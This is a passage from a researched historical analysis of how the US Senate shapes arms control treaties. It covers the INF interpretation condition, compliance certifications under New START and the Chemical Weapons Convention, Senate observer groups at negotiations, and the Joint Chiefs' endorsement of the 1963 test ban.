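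Byrd could risk a close vote because he calculated that the treaty would pass with or without the condition. Reagan had already left for Europe. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) reports fears that election politics would delay the treaty until 1989, and describes the summit as what finally forced the Senate to act.

Hours before the vote, Cohen suggested adding that American law would settle the question if the President and the Senate had reached no common understanding. The addition barely weakened the condition, but it let Republicans support it without openly confronting Reagan. The Senate adopted it on 26 May by 72 to 27. Minority Leader Bob Dole and Lugar were among the Republicans who changed sides. Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican who opposed the condition, accused the administration of "unconditional surrender".

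The next day, Specter tried to write the three tests into the condition and lost 67 to 30. The Senate also rejected a proposal by Pete Wilson of California that no interpretation should bind the United States unless it equally bound the Soviet Union. It then approved the treaty 93 to 5. Helms, Humphrey, Symms, Wallop and Hollings voted no, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*.

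### Reagan's message and the Senate's answer

In a statement that day, Reagan thanked the Senate but said he still had concerns about whether the provisions on interpretation were constitutional (Reagan Library, 1988). He exchanged the instruments of ratification with Gorbachev on 1 June and explained his objections nine days later.

In that message, also published by the Reagan Library, he complained that the condition ranked officials' statements above the intent of the parties, the negotiating record and the parties' later practice, all of which courts consider. He repeated the argument about two versions of one treaty. He refused to accept that a condition could "alter the allocation of rights and duties under the Constitution", and suggested that the Supreme Court might ultimately decide the question. Yet he promised not to change the interpretation of the INF Treaty that his officials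 had given the Senate, and he expected the disagreement to have no practical effect on the treaty.

Claiborne Pell, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, answered that Reagan had to accept the Senate's consent with its conditions and that no later statement could change that. Nunn called the message "entertaining but irrelevant", because a president could not amend the law with a letter.

### What the condition cost and what it gained

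The Los Angeles Times described the condition as a concession made for quick approval. Reagan himself gave up little. He did not have to buy any weapons or renegotiate the missile limits, and Congress had already blocked the SDI tests. He mostly lost a legal argument that he and later presidents could have used on other treaties. The process also took up much of his officials' time, with more than 70 formal hearings and over 1,300 written answers.

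The Senate gained more, largely because it kept repeating the rule. A January 2001 Congressional Research Service study traces the rule through the resolutions on the CFE Treaty in 1991, START I in 1992, Open Skies (a treaty on observation flights) in 1993, START II in 1996, and the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Flank Document in 1997. Each resolution affirmed that the principles applied to all treaties. From 1997 until at least the study's publication, the Senate included a version in its resolution on every treaty it considered, whatever the subject. The administrations of George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton both accepted the principles, so Reagan's objection did not become the settled position of the executive branch.

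Under the rule, a senator can help to fix a treaty's meaning by getting an authoritative answer from an official at a hearing, without needing a separate condition. The Foreign Relations Committee had warned in 1988 that without the rule it would have to attach many conditions on particular provisions to the INF Treaty. Senators continued to seek conditions after they had the rule. They attached 8 to START II and 28 to the Chemical Weapons Convention, often on matters such as cost, compliance and missile defence that no agreed interpretation could settle.

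The condition weakened the claim that a president could ignore the 1972 testimony, but it did not settle what the ABM Treaty meant, because supporters of SDI could still argue that the testimony was ambiguous. The Clinton administration ended that dispute in 1993 by returning to the narrow interpretation.

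## Conditions that require certifications and compliance reports

The interpretation rule protected senators only against a president who changed his account of a treaty. To address the fear that another country would cheat, the Senate requires the President to certify that American intelligence can detect violations and to report on whether there are any.

These requirements have a trigger, a recipient, a deadline and usually a consequence. The President is responsible for every requirement in the table. The New START text comes from the Congressional Record, and the START II text is the resolution put before the Senate in January 1996 (Congressional Record, 1996). The chemical weapons text comes from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a record of hearings held shortly before the vote.

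| Condition | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | What the President must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START 1 | He determines that Russian violations or similar conduct threaten US national security | Senate | Report "promptly" after seeking talks | Consult, seek an urgent top-level meeting, report on whether to stay in the treaty |
| New START 2 | None | Senate | Before entry into force, then every year | Certify that the United States can monitor Russia effectively |
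| New START 4 | He determines that Russia intends to break out of the limits | Foreign Relations and Armed Services Committees | Immediately | Inform them, so that they can consider withdrawal |
| New START 10 | None | The same committees | 31 January each year | Certify Russian compliance or describe the violations |
| START II 1 | As in New START 1, but for any party to START I or II | Senate | Report "promptly" | Consult, report, seek a meeting and, if violations persist, seek a Senate resolution supporting the treaties |
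| Chemical weapons 10(C) | None | One foreign affairs committee in each house | 1 January each year | Certify compliance country by country or assess the problems |
| Chemical weapons 12 | He determines that a violation threatens US national security | Senate | Report "promptly" | Seek an inspection, talks and sanctions, and consult the Senate again after a year |

The President largely decides when these requirements take effect. New START's condition 1 requires him to act on a Russian violation only if he decides that it threatens national security. Condition 4 requires him to consult the Director of National Intelligence about a breakout (an expansion beyond the treaty's limits) but leaves the decision to him.

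### Certifications that can hold up a treaty

New START could not lawfully take effect until the President had made the first certification under condition 2. He had to certify that national technical means (a country's own satellites and sensors), together with the treaty's inspections and data exchanges, were enough for effective monitoring and timely warning of a breakout. The equivalent certification for START II was due within 90 days after the United States deposited its instrument of ratification, so it could not delay ratification.

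Annual reports also come too late. The President had to repeat the condition 2 certification every year, but the resolution set no penalty if he could not do so.

Certifications due before ratification have seldom caused long delays. New START entered into force 45 days after the Senate's vote. Bill Clinton ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention the day after the Senate consented. Before doing so, he had to certify, among other things, that every member of the Australia Group, an informal forum in which governments coordinate controls on chemical exports, had promised to maintain its controls. Officials had presumably obtained those promises before the vote, as they did soon afterwards with the NATO statement on the Flank Document.

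### START II, the Moscow Treaty and chemical weapons

The START II resolution had a stronger remedy for persistent violations than the New START resolution. The President would have had to ask the Senate for a resolution supporting continued adherence, which would have given opponents another chance to attack the treaty. New START's condition 1 requires only that the President report on whether to remain in the treaty.

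New START was stricter about annual reports. A declaration in the START II resolution only "calls upon the President" to report by 31 January each year on reductions, Russian compliance and any dangerous imbalance in forces. New START's condition 10 made a very similar list binding. Because START II never entered into force, neither its noncompliance procedure nor its annual report was really tested.

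The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no inspections or data exchanges of its own, so the United States relied on those under START I, which expired in December 2009. The Senate required an annual report with American force levels and a best estimate of Russia's. The report could help senators follow the reductions, but it gave American officials no new access to Russian bases.

Condition 10 of the chemical weapons resolution required much more, partly because senators knew that monitoring would be poor. The text cites the intelligence community's "low level of confidence" in its ability to monitor compliance. Besides the President's annual report, the condition required at least four briefings a year and a separate report from the Director of Central Intelligence. The director had to cover chemical weapons activity country by country and state how confident the agencies were about each monitoring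 task. A classified annex had to list everything the United States spent on monitoring.

The same condition said that the convention served American interests only if every party complied strictly. No administration has applied that standard literally. The U.S. State Department (2017) could not certify Iran, Russia or Syria in compliance, but the United States stayed in the convention.

### The chemical weapons reports

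The 2018 report was much harsher on Russia. After attackers used a military-grade nerve agent against two people in Britain on 4 March 2018, the U.S. State Department (2018) certified that Russia and Syria were "in non-compliance". This was an accusation, whereas an inability to certify compliance may only mean that evidence is missing. Condition 10 did not require the department to make that accusation, since it could have listed Russia as uncertified again and described the problem.

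In April 2022 the department again faulted Russia, along with Iran, Myanmar and Syria, in its general compliance report, a separate annual survey that covers many agreements (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*).

Condition 10(C) sets a deadline of 1 January but no penalty for lateness, and the public reports have often come out months late. The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2019) is dated 15 April, and the 2022 and 2024 editions also date from April. The 2024 edition appears to be the latest public one, though the duty to report has no end date.

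### New START and the finding of 2023

For years the New START reports were reassuring. *Trust Without Verification* (Schneider, 2022) notes that the State Department still certified Russian compliance in early 2022.

Inspections had been on hold since March 2020, when both governments agreed to pause them because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Washington gave notice of an inspection, and Russia then exempted all its facilities. It cited a clause on temporary exemptions and complained that travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. According to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a survey in the American Journal of International Law, Washington answered that the clause covered specific problems at specific sites. In November Russia called off a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two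 countries discussed how to carry out the treaty.

On 31 January 2023, the deadline for the annual report, the State Department told Congress that it could not certify Russia in compliance. It found that Russia had violated the treaty by refusing inspections and by failing to hold the meeting. It also could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads throughout 2022. Russia had declared 1,549 that September. According to the Arms Control Association, the department still judged that Russia's noncompliance did not threaten American national security.

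That judgment mattered because a finding of a threat triggers condition 1. Without that finding, the President apparently had no duty under the condition to seek a top-level meeting or report on whether the United States should stay in the treaty.

Three weeks later Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, though Russian officials promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and adopted countermeasures. These are steps that would normally breach an obligation, but international law allows them in response to another country's breach if they are proportionate and reversible.

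The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists four countermeasures. From 30 March, the United States withheld its twice-yearly data. From 1 June, it also withheld notifications about the status and location of weapons, revoked Russian inspectors' visas, and declined to provide telemetry, the technical data that missiles transmit during test flights. It still observed the treaty's numerical limits and notified Russia of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. In May, it published its overall force totals, a small part of the withheld data.

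The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), covering 2024, was more worrying. The department had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far beyond the limits, but thought it "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. It called this a serious compliance concern, but again found no threat to national security.

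The Senate had tried to guard against this situation by stating in condition 2 its opinion that an inability to monitor Russian compliance "would constitute a threat" to national security interests. The treaty's verification measures had stopped, and the department admitted in 2025 that they had supplied information that satellites and sensors could not provide on their own. It could still conclude that there was no threat, because the Senate had stated only an opinion and some monitoring was still possible.

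### Why effective verification is a judgment

A president who certifies that monitoring is effective is making a judgment rather than reporting a measurement. In 1988 Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Ronald Reagan, gave a widely used definition under which verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side any benefit. Applying this definition requires deciding how large a violation must be to matter, how likely detection should be and how much time a response would take.

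New START's warhead inspections illustrate the problem. At a Russian missile base, officials declared how many warheads each missile carried, and American inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. They could do this up to ten times a year. As a simplified example, suppose Russia had 500 missiles and had secretly overloaded 20 of them. Ten random checks would have about a one in three chance of finding at least one. With 100 overloaded missiles, the chance would be about nine in ten.

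The calculation cannot show whether a one in three chance of detection is good enough. It may be if 20 overloaded missiles would make no difference in a war, but that also depends on how quickly the United States could respond. The Federation of American Scientists' February 2026 analysis, *The Aftermath*, estimates that the United States could load hundreds of stored nuclear weapons onto bombers within days or weeks. A senator who regards any Russian violation as proof of bad faith may reasonably want a much higher chance of detection than one who worries only about a large build-up.

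The State Department acknowledged that inspections would not have removed all the uncertainty in 2024. Without inspections, officials still had national technical means, which, according to the Federation, they relied on when they concluded that Russia might have exceeded the limit.

In *Next Steps in Arms Control*, Dodge (2025) calls official statements that there was no evidence of Russian noncompliance "wholly misleading" if the United States cannot monitor compliance. Her criticism is strong for small excesses in warheads, which are hard to see from outside, but weaker for a large build-up, which the department was confident it would have noticed.

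### Cheap votes or a useful record?

There is good evidence that a president gives up little at the time of the vote by agreeing to reports. In its summary of the chemical weapons conditions, the committee noted that the Clinton administration was "prepared to accept" Condition 10. The condition took up officials' time but did not require a renegotiation or a new weapon. In November 2011, Barack Obama delegated New START's annual report to the Secretary of State, who passed it to an under secretary the next month.

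It is less clear whether reports win many votes. The committee listed Condition 10 as one of Jesse Helms's demands, but Helms still voted against the convention. Reports probably help most with senators who already lean towards a treaty and want some protection if it goes wrong.

Compliance findings can do more political damage to later presidents. After the 2023 finding, four Republican members of Congress criticized Joe Biden for having "naively" extended New START in 2021 and called for continued nuclear modernization. Three Democratic committee chairmen, who stressed their past support for arms control, warned that Russian compliance would be "critical to Senate consideration" of any future treaty with Moscow on long-range weapons.

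Others argue that the reports build a record for later action, and the 2023 report did set out the American legal case on inspections before Putin's suspension. But Russia's breaches gave the United States the right to take countermeasures with or without a report to the Senate. Most of the countermeasures also responded to Russia's decision, after the report, to stop sending data and notifications. The Heritage Foundation's *The Russians Aren’t Complying With the New START Nuclear Arms Control Treaty* asked what Biden was "really going to do" about the violations, but Condition 10 did not oblige him to do anything about them.

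The INF Treaty better supports the idea that a record can lead to withdrawal. The State Department publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014, and the United States withdrew in 2019. The accusation appeared in the general compliance report, which federal law requires, so the government did not need a ratification condition to make it. The United States never withdrew from New START, but critics of the treaty still used the record. In January 2026 Brian Mast (2026), the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited the State Department's list of countermeasures in a letter about New START to Secretary of State Marco Rubio.

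Condition 10 mainly added a yearly deadline. Every January, officials had to certify Russian compliance or explain in detail why they could not, even if they would have preferred to stay quiet. *New START Has Expired. Congress’s Oversight Tools Shouldn’t*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, adds that members of Congress used the reports to question officials in private and to influence public opinion.

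New START expired on 5 February 2026, and its reporting requirements ended with it. A final annual report was due on 31 January, but the January 2025 edition seems to be the last public one. The general compliance report does not depend on New START, and the U.S. State Department (2025) issued an edition in April 2025. NTI wants Congress to put new reporting requirements into the annual defence bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), Russian officials promised on 11 February to respect the treaty's limits as long as the United States did. New START's conditions no longer require the President to tell the Senate whether Russia has kept that promise.

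## Senators as observers of the negotiations

Presidents have tried to involve senators while negotiators are still working on a treaty's text. If senators object at that stage, negotiators can try to fix the draft. After signature, the President has to answer the same objection with a condition or a side payment, or reopen negotiations with the other country.

Jimmy Carter and Omar Torrijos signed the Panama Canal treaties in September 1977, but after hearings in Congress they had to meet again in October to issue a statement clarifying American rights. The Congressional Research Service notes that Senate leaders from both parties also visited Panama to discuss changes. The Senate later wrote the statement into the Neutrality Treaty as two amendments.

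### Senators at the table before 1985

George Washington sometimes sent the Senate his envoys' instructions. In 1792 senators approved the instructions for talks with Spain and promised to consent to any treaty that followed them. The practice soon ended. In 1794 the Senate rejected a motion to ask Washington what John Jay would negotiate with Britain.

Later presidents appointed some senators as negotiators. William McKinley named three to the commission that negotiated peace with Spain in 1898. Warren Harding chose Henry Cabot Lodge and Oscar Underwood for the arms conference of 1921–22, which produced four treaties, and Herbert Hoover sent two senators to the London naval conference of 1930. Woodrow Wilson had taken none to Paris in 1919, and many people thought this contributed to the defeat of the Treaty of Versailles. Partly because of that failure, four of the eight American delegates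 who helped complete the UN Charter in 1945 were members of Congress. A few years later, the Foreign Relations Committee suggested specific wording for the North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO.

Using senators as negotiators raised two objections. The Constitution bars members of Congress from holding other federal offices, and lawyers disagree about whether a temporary place on a delegation counts as one. A senator on a delegation might also have to follow the President's instructions and later vote on the result. When James Madison picked Senator James Bayard and House Speaker Henry Clay to negotiate peace with Britain in 1814, both resigned from Congress. The usual compromise has been to invite members of Congress as advisers or observers.

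### The Arms Control Observer Group

On 3 January 1985 the Senate unanimously approved a resolution calling for a team of observers at arms talks with the Soviet Union. Its sponsors were Bob Dole, the Republican majority leader, and Robert Byrd, the Democratic minority leader. *Dole, Byrd Select Senate Observers for Arms Talks with Soviets* (1985), issued by Dole's office the next day, named five members from each party. Ted Stevens of Alaska was chairman and Sam Nunn co-chairman. Dole and Byrd also had seats, bringing the total to twelve.

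The two leaders were responding to a backlog of unratified treaties. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Evolution of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group*, presidents had signed three arms control treaties with Moscow between 1974 and 1979 that the United States still had not ratified. Two of them limited nuclear tests and the third was SALT II. Byrd thought the Senate was partly to blame, because the Foreign Relations Committee became expert on each treaty while most other senators learned the issues only after negotiations had ended. Ronald Reagan endorsed the group, and his Secretary of State, George Shultz, expected it to help unite the Senate.

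The group's members took turns as observers, and a delegation attended the opening of the Geneva talks in March 1985. In Geneva, members could question the American negotiators and comment in confidence on the American position. In Washington, the group held closed briefings for senators and their staff, and some staff could read classified papers.

The group's formal duties were to advise the American negotiators and report to the Senate. Its members could meet Soviet delegates only informally and had no authority to bargain. In practice, the line between observing and negotiating was probably less clear, since a Soviet diplomat who heard over dinner that senators would never accept a provision had learned something useful about the American position.

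### INF and START I

The group followed the talks that led to the INF Treaty and START I, as well as negotiations on conventional forces, chemical weapons and missile defence. Senators wanted to join it, and in May 1989, according to a memo in the Dole Archives (1989), Orrin Hatch of Utah asked for a place. Dole's aide explained that the group had just expanded and was unlikely to do so again soon, so Hatch's office asked whether he could at least take Dole's seat on a trip.

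Malcolm Wallop, who was on Dole's founding list, voted against the INF Treaty, so the Federation's history is wrong that every original member voted for it. The history makes the same claim about START I, so that claim needs to be checked against the roll call.

Byrd and Nunn had both been in the observer group since 1985, but early access did not prevent the late disputes over the INF Treaty's inspections, futuristic weapons and negotiating record.

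Some observers became useful allies. Richard Lugar, a founding member, led the effort to table several of the conservatives' proposals in 1988, and in 2010 he was New START's strongest Republican supporter. He was the last founding member still in the Senate when he left, according to the University of Maryland's *Strengthening Senate Oversight of Nuclear Security*. Lugar is the senator the group is most likely to have trained, although Dole had picked its members for the expertise and commitment they already had.

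### The National Security Working Group and New START

In 1999 Majority Leader Trent Lott had the group renamed the National Security Working Group and added talks on missile defence and export controls to its work. It did little under George W. Bush, whose administration negotiated few binding arms control agreements.

Jon Kyl of Arizona, the group's leading Republican, revived the demand for access in 2009. On 1 April he wrote to Rose Gottemoeller to ask for regular briefings. Barack Obama had nominated her to the State Department post responsible for the coming talks with Russia, but the Senate had not yet confirmed her. The next day the Department promised "regular and complete briefings", as the letters in the Congressional Record's *START* (2009) show. By June Kyl was complaining that the administration had to "reverse course quickly" and consult senators properly.

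American officials briefed the group during the ten months before the treaty was signed in April 2010. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Senate staff opened the meetings to everyone on the Foreign Relations and Armed Services Committees, partly to stop Kyl from disrupting them. About half of those invited attended. John Kerry or Carl Levin, both senior Democrats, chaired the meetings and came prepared to answer objections.

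Only two senators went to Geneva to observe the talks, Kyl and Dianne Feinstein of California. They filed a classified memo for the group's members. On 21 November 2009 Kyl gave a speech, printed in the Congressional Record as *NSWG Travel* (2009), that drew on his conversations with both delegations. He was shocked that the negotiators had barely discussed what would happen after START I and its inspections expired in two weeks, and said this "borders on malpractice."

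Kyl had a point, because START I expired on 5 December 2009 without a replacement. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The New START Treaty* (2010), Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, issued a joint statement promising to keep working together "in the spirit of" the old treaty. New START did not enter into force until February 2011.

### What access costs a president

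Kyl's speech shows one of the drawbacks of having senators observe negotiations. He suggested that Russia thought it had the advantage because Obama would be embarrassed to collect his Nobel Peace Prize in December without a treaty. Russian negotiators could read the speech, and though they may have reached the same conclusion on their own, a president would not want an official observer to say it publicly during the talks.

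Briefings also gave more people access to sensitive information. In October 2009 a blogger obtained a memo from Kyl's staff the day before the briefing it was meant for, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Dead Hand, START and Strategy Stability* (2009). The Federation's history cites another memo, from Kyl to the group's Republicans after the Geneva trip, which appeared on Foreign Policy magazine's website. Both memos came from a critic of the talks, and neither is evidence that anyone leaked a classified American position.

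The larger drawback was that senators began saying what they wanted in return for their votes before there was a treaty. The table lists their main demands before the signing on 8 April 2010. Most of the letters appear in Walker's *Senate Consideration of New START*. The source for the February letter is the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Kyl Tries to Make Something out of Nothing on New START* (2010).

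| Date | Senators | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | Kyl | A one- or two-year extension of START I, and a plan to modernize nuclear weapons and their factories |
| July 2009 | Kyl, Joe Lieberman and others | No restrictions on missile defence |
| December 2009 | All 40 Republicans and Lieberman | "A significant program to modernize our nuclear deterrent" in return for further cuts |
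| February 2010 | Kyl, John McCain and Lieberman | No Russian limits on missile defence by way of the treaty |
| March 2010 | Mitch McConnell and Kyl | No link between the treaty and missile defence, even in a separate Russian statement |

Forty-one senators signed the December letter, seven more than it takes to block a treaty in a full Senate. The administration could therefore see early that it would have to offer something on modernization. It responded by requesting $624 million more for the coming year and $5 billion more over five years in its next budget. Walker describes this as an attempt to head off Republican criticism.

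The senators' demands had less effect on the treaty's text. The signed treaty's preamble mentioned a link to missile defence, and Russia issued the kind of separate statement that McConnell and Kyl had warned against. American negotiators refused any limit on missile defence deployments beyond the ban on converting launchers, but the administration had its own reasons for refusing.

Access to the negotiations does not fully explain these demands. Any senator can write a letter, and press reports apparently prompted the one in February. But the group gave Kyl standing with other Republicans. He could tell them that he had sat through the briefings and been to Geneva, so both his approval and his opposition carried more weight. The White House bargained with him for months before the talks broke down in November 2010, as Collina reported in *Obama Pushes for Vote on New START* (2010).

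The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Thoughts on Strengthening Senate Oversight of Nuclear Arms Control* (2013) argues that Kyl's role also helped the treaty, because by negotiating with him its supporters could show other Republicans that they were serious about maintaining the nuclear stockpile. That is plausible, but the benefit would come more from the bargaining than from the briefings.

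### Did access win votes?

Levin told the Senate in 2013 that early briefings had let the administration answer concerns before they became problems in the New START debate (*Authorizing Expenditures by Committees*, Congressional Record, 2013). He gave no example of a provision that changed or a senator who changed sides.

The votes offer only slight support for his view. Thirteen Republicans voted for New START, and four of them belonged to the Working Group: Lugar, Bob Corker, George Voinovich and Thad Cochran. If Republicans held ten seats in the group, as under the rules adopted in 2013, then 40 percent of its Republicans voted yes, compared with 28 percent of the other 32, a difference of about one senator. The comparison is also less informative because many senators outside the group could attend the briefings. Even if the briefings had won over Corker, Voinovich and Cochran, the treaty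 would have passed without them, by 68 votes to 29.

Votes on other treaties suggest that access mattered less than the politics of the time. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty almost unanimously thirteen years before the Observer Group existed, and it approved the Moscow Treaty with no votes against while the Working Group was nearly inactive. Twenty-six senators voted against the Chemical Weapons Convention even though the Observer Group had followed the negotiations. In the 1980s both parties wanted arms control, and conservatives trusted the president. Those conditions alone could explain both the creation of the group and the large majorities for INF and START I. The Federation's history acknowledges that this makes the group's influence hard to measure.

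Early advice also fails when negotiators cannot or will not follow it. The Senate set up an observer group for climate talks in 1991, and in July 1997 it passed a resolution stating its requirements for the Kyoto Protocol. The text negotiators adopted that December did not meet them.

The best evidence for early access comes from the 1940s, when members of Congress helped plan the United Nations and suggested wording for the North Atlantic Treaty. In both cases, senators could point to their own work in the text. New START has no comparable example. An unnamed Senate staffer quoted in the Federation's history said that, for Kyl, the group was "just a tool to stop the policy". If so, better briefings would not have changed his mind.

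### The Working Group today

In March 2013 Rand Paul of Kentucky tried to eliminate the Working Group's annual budget of about $700,000. He said there were no public records of a meeting in the previous three years, and that the Foreign Relations Committee already did the same job. He lost 53 to 44. Corker, who had been a member of the group during New START, voted with him.

The rules that the Senate then adopted give each party ten of the group's 20 seats (Congressional Record, 2013). The group may send members as official observers to negotiations on weapons, missile defences or export controls. The rules were due to expire on 31 December 2016, but Senate leaders still cited them when they appointed members in 2025. Deb Fischer of Nebraska leads the group's Republicans (Congressional Record, 2025), and Jack Reed of Rhode Island leads its Democrats (Congressional Record, *Appointments*,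 2025). Another member, Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire, had voted for Paul's amendment.

Proposals to bring back the older Observer Group date mainly from 2013 and 2014. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wanted Senate leaders to start before any treaty was close to a vote, and to choose members who would take the work seriously. Starting early is good advice, since New START's negotiators were trying to finish before START I expired. Choosing members is harder, because a group of likely supporters would not bring a president many new votes, while a group that included determined opponents could end up like the one in 2009.

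These groups also depend heavily on a few interested senators. The Senate's NATO Observer Group, which dates from 1997, has lapsed and returned several times. Shaheen and Thom Tillis of North Carolina revived it in 2018 and want to make it permanent before they leave the Senate. Their bill to do so has stalled partly because senators disagree about which committees should supply the group's leaders, according to NOTUS's *The Senate’s NATO Backstop Is About to Lose Its Biggest Champions*.

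On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the United States, Russia and China announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated the same day, lists the Working Group among the channels through which senators could request briefings. If the dialogue turns into negotiations on weapons, the group could also send observers, though under the 2013 rules the majority and minority leaders would both have to approve the trip.

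## Endorsements from the Joint Chiefs and the weapons laboratories

Few senators can judge for themselves whether a warhead will still work after twenty years without a test, or whether another country could hide a nuclear explosion. For expert judgment on nuclear treaties, they have turned mainly to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the President's senior military advisers, and to the directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia.

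### Why an endorsement has a price

Military support also makes a vote for a treaty easier for a senator to defend. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009) describes undecided senators who think the arguments are evenly balanced, who want a better public case for voting yes, or who hope to obtain defence programmes in return for their votes. According to the report, debate seldom changes such votes, but bargaining often does.

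A president can order the Joint Chiefs to carry out a treaty, but he cannot order them to defend it convincingly when senators question them in public. An officer who seems to be testifying under pressure does little to help the White House. The Chiefs can therefore ask for something in return for their support, as they did in 1972 when they tied their backing for SALT I to new weapons.

The bargain usually begins when experts object to a treaty in private. The President promises a programme to reduce the risks, the experts testify in favour of the treaty because of that promise, and doubtful senators cite the testimony when they vote. The best-documented case is the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, because many of the private papers are now public.

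### The Chiefs change their position

By early 1963, talks on banning all nuclear tests had stalled over inspections inside the Soviet Union. On 2 July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests, the hardest to detect from abroad, would remain legal.

The Chiefs had just testified against a complete ban, and they disliked this version too. On 9 July their chairman, Maxwell Taylor, told Kennedy their objections. The John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *Newly Declassified 1963 Presidential Recording Presents Executive Exchange* (2007) quotes Kennedy's reply. Kennedy was happy for the Chiefs to testify openly later, but feared that a formal finding against the treaty would leak while his envoy was negotiating in Moscow.

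A week later the Chiefs approved such a finding. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (1963) called a limited ban "militarily disadvantageous" and said that only "overriding nonmilitary considerations" could justify it. It argued that the United States would be unable to catch up with Soviet work on very large bombs or fully test whether its missile silos could survive a nuclear attack, and that the Soviet Union might get away with small tests high over the southern hemisphere or an occasional large one in outer space. According to Walter Poole's official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (2011), Taylor had wanted the milder "compensating" instead of "overriding", but the heads of the Army and Air Force outargued him. The Chiefs never sent the memorandum to Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense.

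The Joint Chiefs endorsed the treaty on 12 August. Kennedy had met them on 24 July, promised not to reduce military readiness, and asked them to consider more than military factors. Taylor then wrote to Secretary of State Dean Rusk for advice on the treaty's political effects. The Chiefs also consulted intelligence officials and scientists, most of whom doubted that the Soviet Union could gain much by cheating without a serious risk of detection. The treaty let either side withdraw on 90 days' notice, which met one of their demands.

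The Joint Chiefs' *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* still listed military disadvantages, but the Chiefs now gave them less weight. They wrote that they had not previously thought the largest bombs important, and that Soviet cheating would be "a relatively minor factor" if the United States maintained adequate safeguards. They judged that a treaty that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons or divided the Soviet Union from China would make up for the technical losses. They worried most that "euphoria" would make the West neglect its defences.

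The Joint Chiefs asked for four safeguards: aggressive underground testing, modern weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and better monitoring of Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity. The military facts had hardly changed since July, so the safeguards and the political arguments probably won the Chiefs' support. The safeguards also let them support the treaty without taking back their warnings.

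At a meeting on 30 July, administration officials agreed that the Senate needed to hear military views (Smith, 1963, *Summary Record of NSC Standing Group Meeting No. 11*). They also discussed how to answer Edward Teller, a prominent physicist and critic of the treaty, and one suggestion was to poll Nobel Prize winners.

Senators pressed Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief, hardest. He testified that the treaty's military and technical effects alone amounted to "a net disadvantage", but that political considerations had persuaded him to support it. According to the newspaper report *S.A.C. Head Against Test-Ban Treaty*, he thought he would have recommended against the treaty if it had still been a proposal. He denied that Kennedy had pressured him, though in May the White House had extended his term by only one year, half the usual length.

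The laboratories never reached a common position on the test ban treaty. The FAS Newsletter's *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963), published by a scientists' group that supported the treaty, reported that Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos testified for it and John Foster of Livermore testified against it.

### Kennedy's letter and the vote

The Foreign Relations Committee backed the treaty by 16 to 1, but a subcommittee of the Armed Services Committee warned of "serious—perhaps even formidable" disadvantages. On 9 September the Senate's two party leaders, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, suggested that Kennedy restate his policies in writing.

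Kennedy's reply, *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963), contained eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances". Four covered the Chiefs' safeguards. The other four concerned the use of nuclear weapons in war, Soviet forces in Cuba, the status of East Germany, and nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation. Kennedy noted that his officials had already said most of this to Senate committees, so he was mainly putting his own name to their promises.

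| What the Chiefs wanted | What Kennedy promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive underground testing | "Vigorously and diligently" continued tests, with the necessary money and staff | About 700 tests by September 1992, when the United States stopped |
| Modern laboratories | Strong laboratories and a vigorous weapons programme | The laboratories kept designing weapons and later took on the job of maintaining them without tests |
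| Readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly | "A posture of readiness" | Gerald Ford settled for a "basic capability" in 1976, and Congress barred spending on it in 1993 |
| Better monitoring | Expanded and improved detection facilities, "as required" | The first satellites built to detect nuclear explosions went into orbit in October 1963 |

The Congressional Research Service credits the assurances with helping to win over Dirksen, who brought other senators with him. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 to 19.

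Early counts of support had been unreliable. In the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963), CIA director John McCone noted that a colleague expected Henry Jackson, Stuart Symington and Richard Russell to back the treaty. At dinner that evening Jackson refused to commit himself and complained at length about McNamara's handling of the TFX, a new fighter aircraft. Jackson and Symington eventually gave the treaty lukewarm support, but Russell opposed it.

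If the Chiefs had publicly opposed the treaty, it could well have lost more than the 14 votes it had to spare, since several powerful senators were already reluctant. But McCone had predicted in July that neither Congress nor the public would welcome a protest from the Chiefs. The safeguards probably mattered a great deal, though nobody can prove that the treaty would have failed without them.

### Did the safeguards defeat the treaty's purpose?

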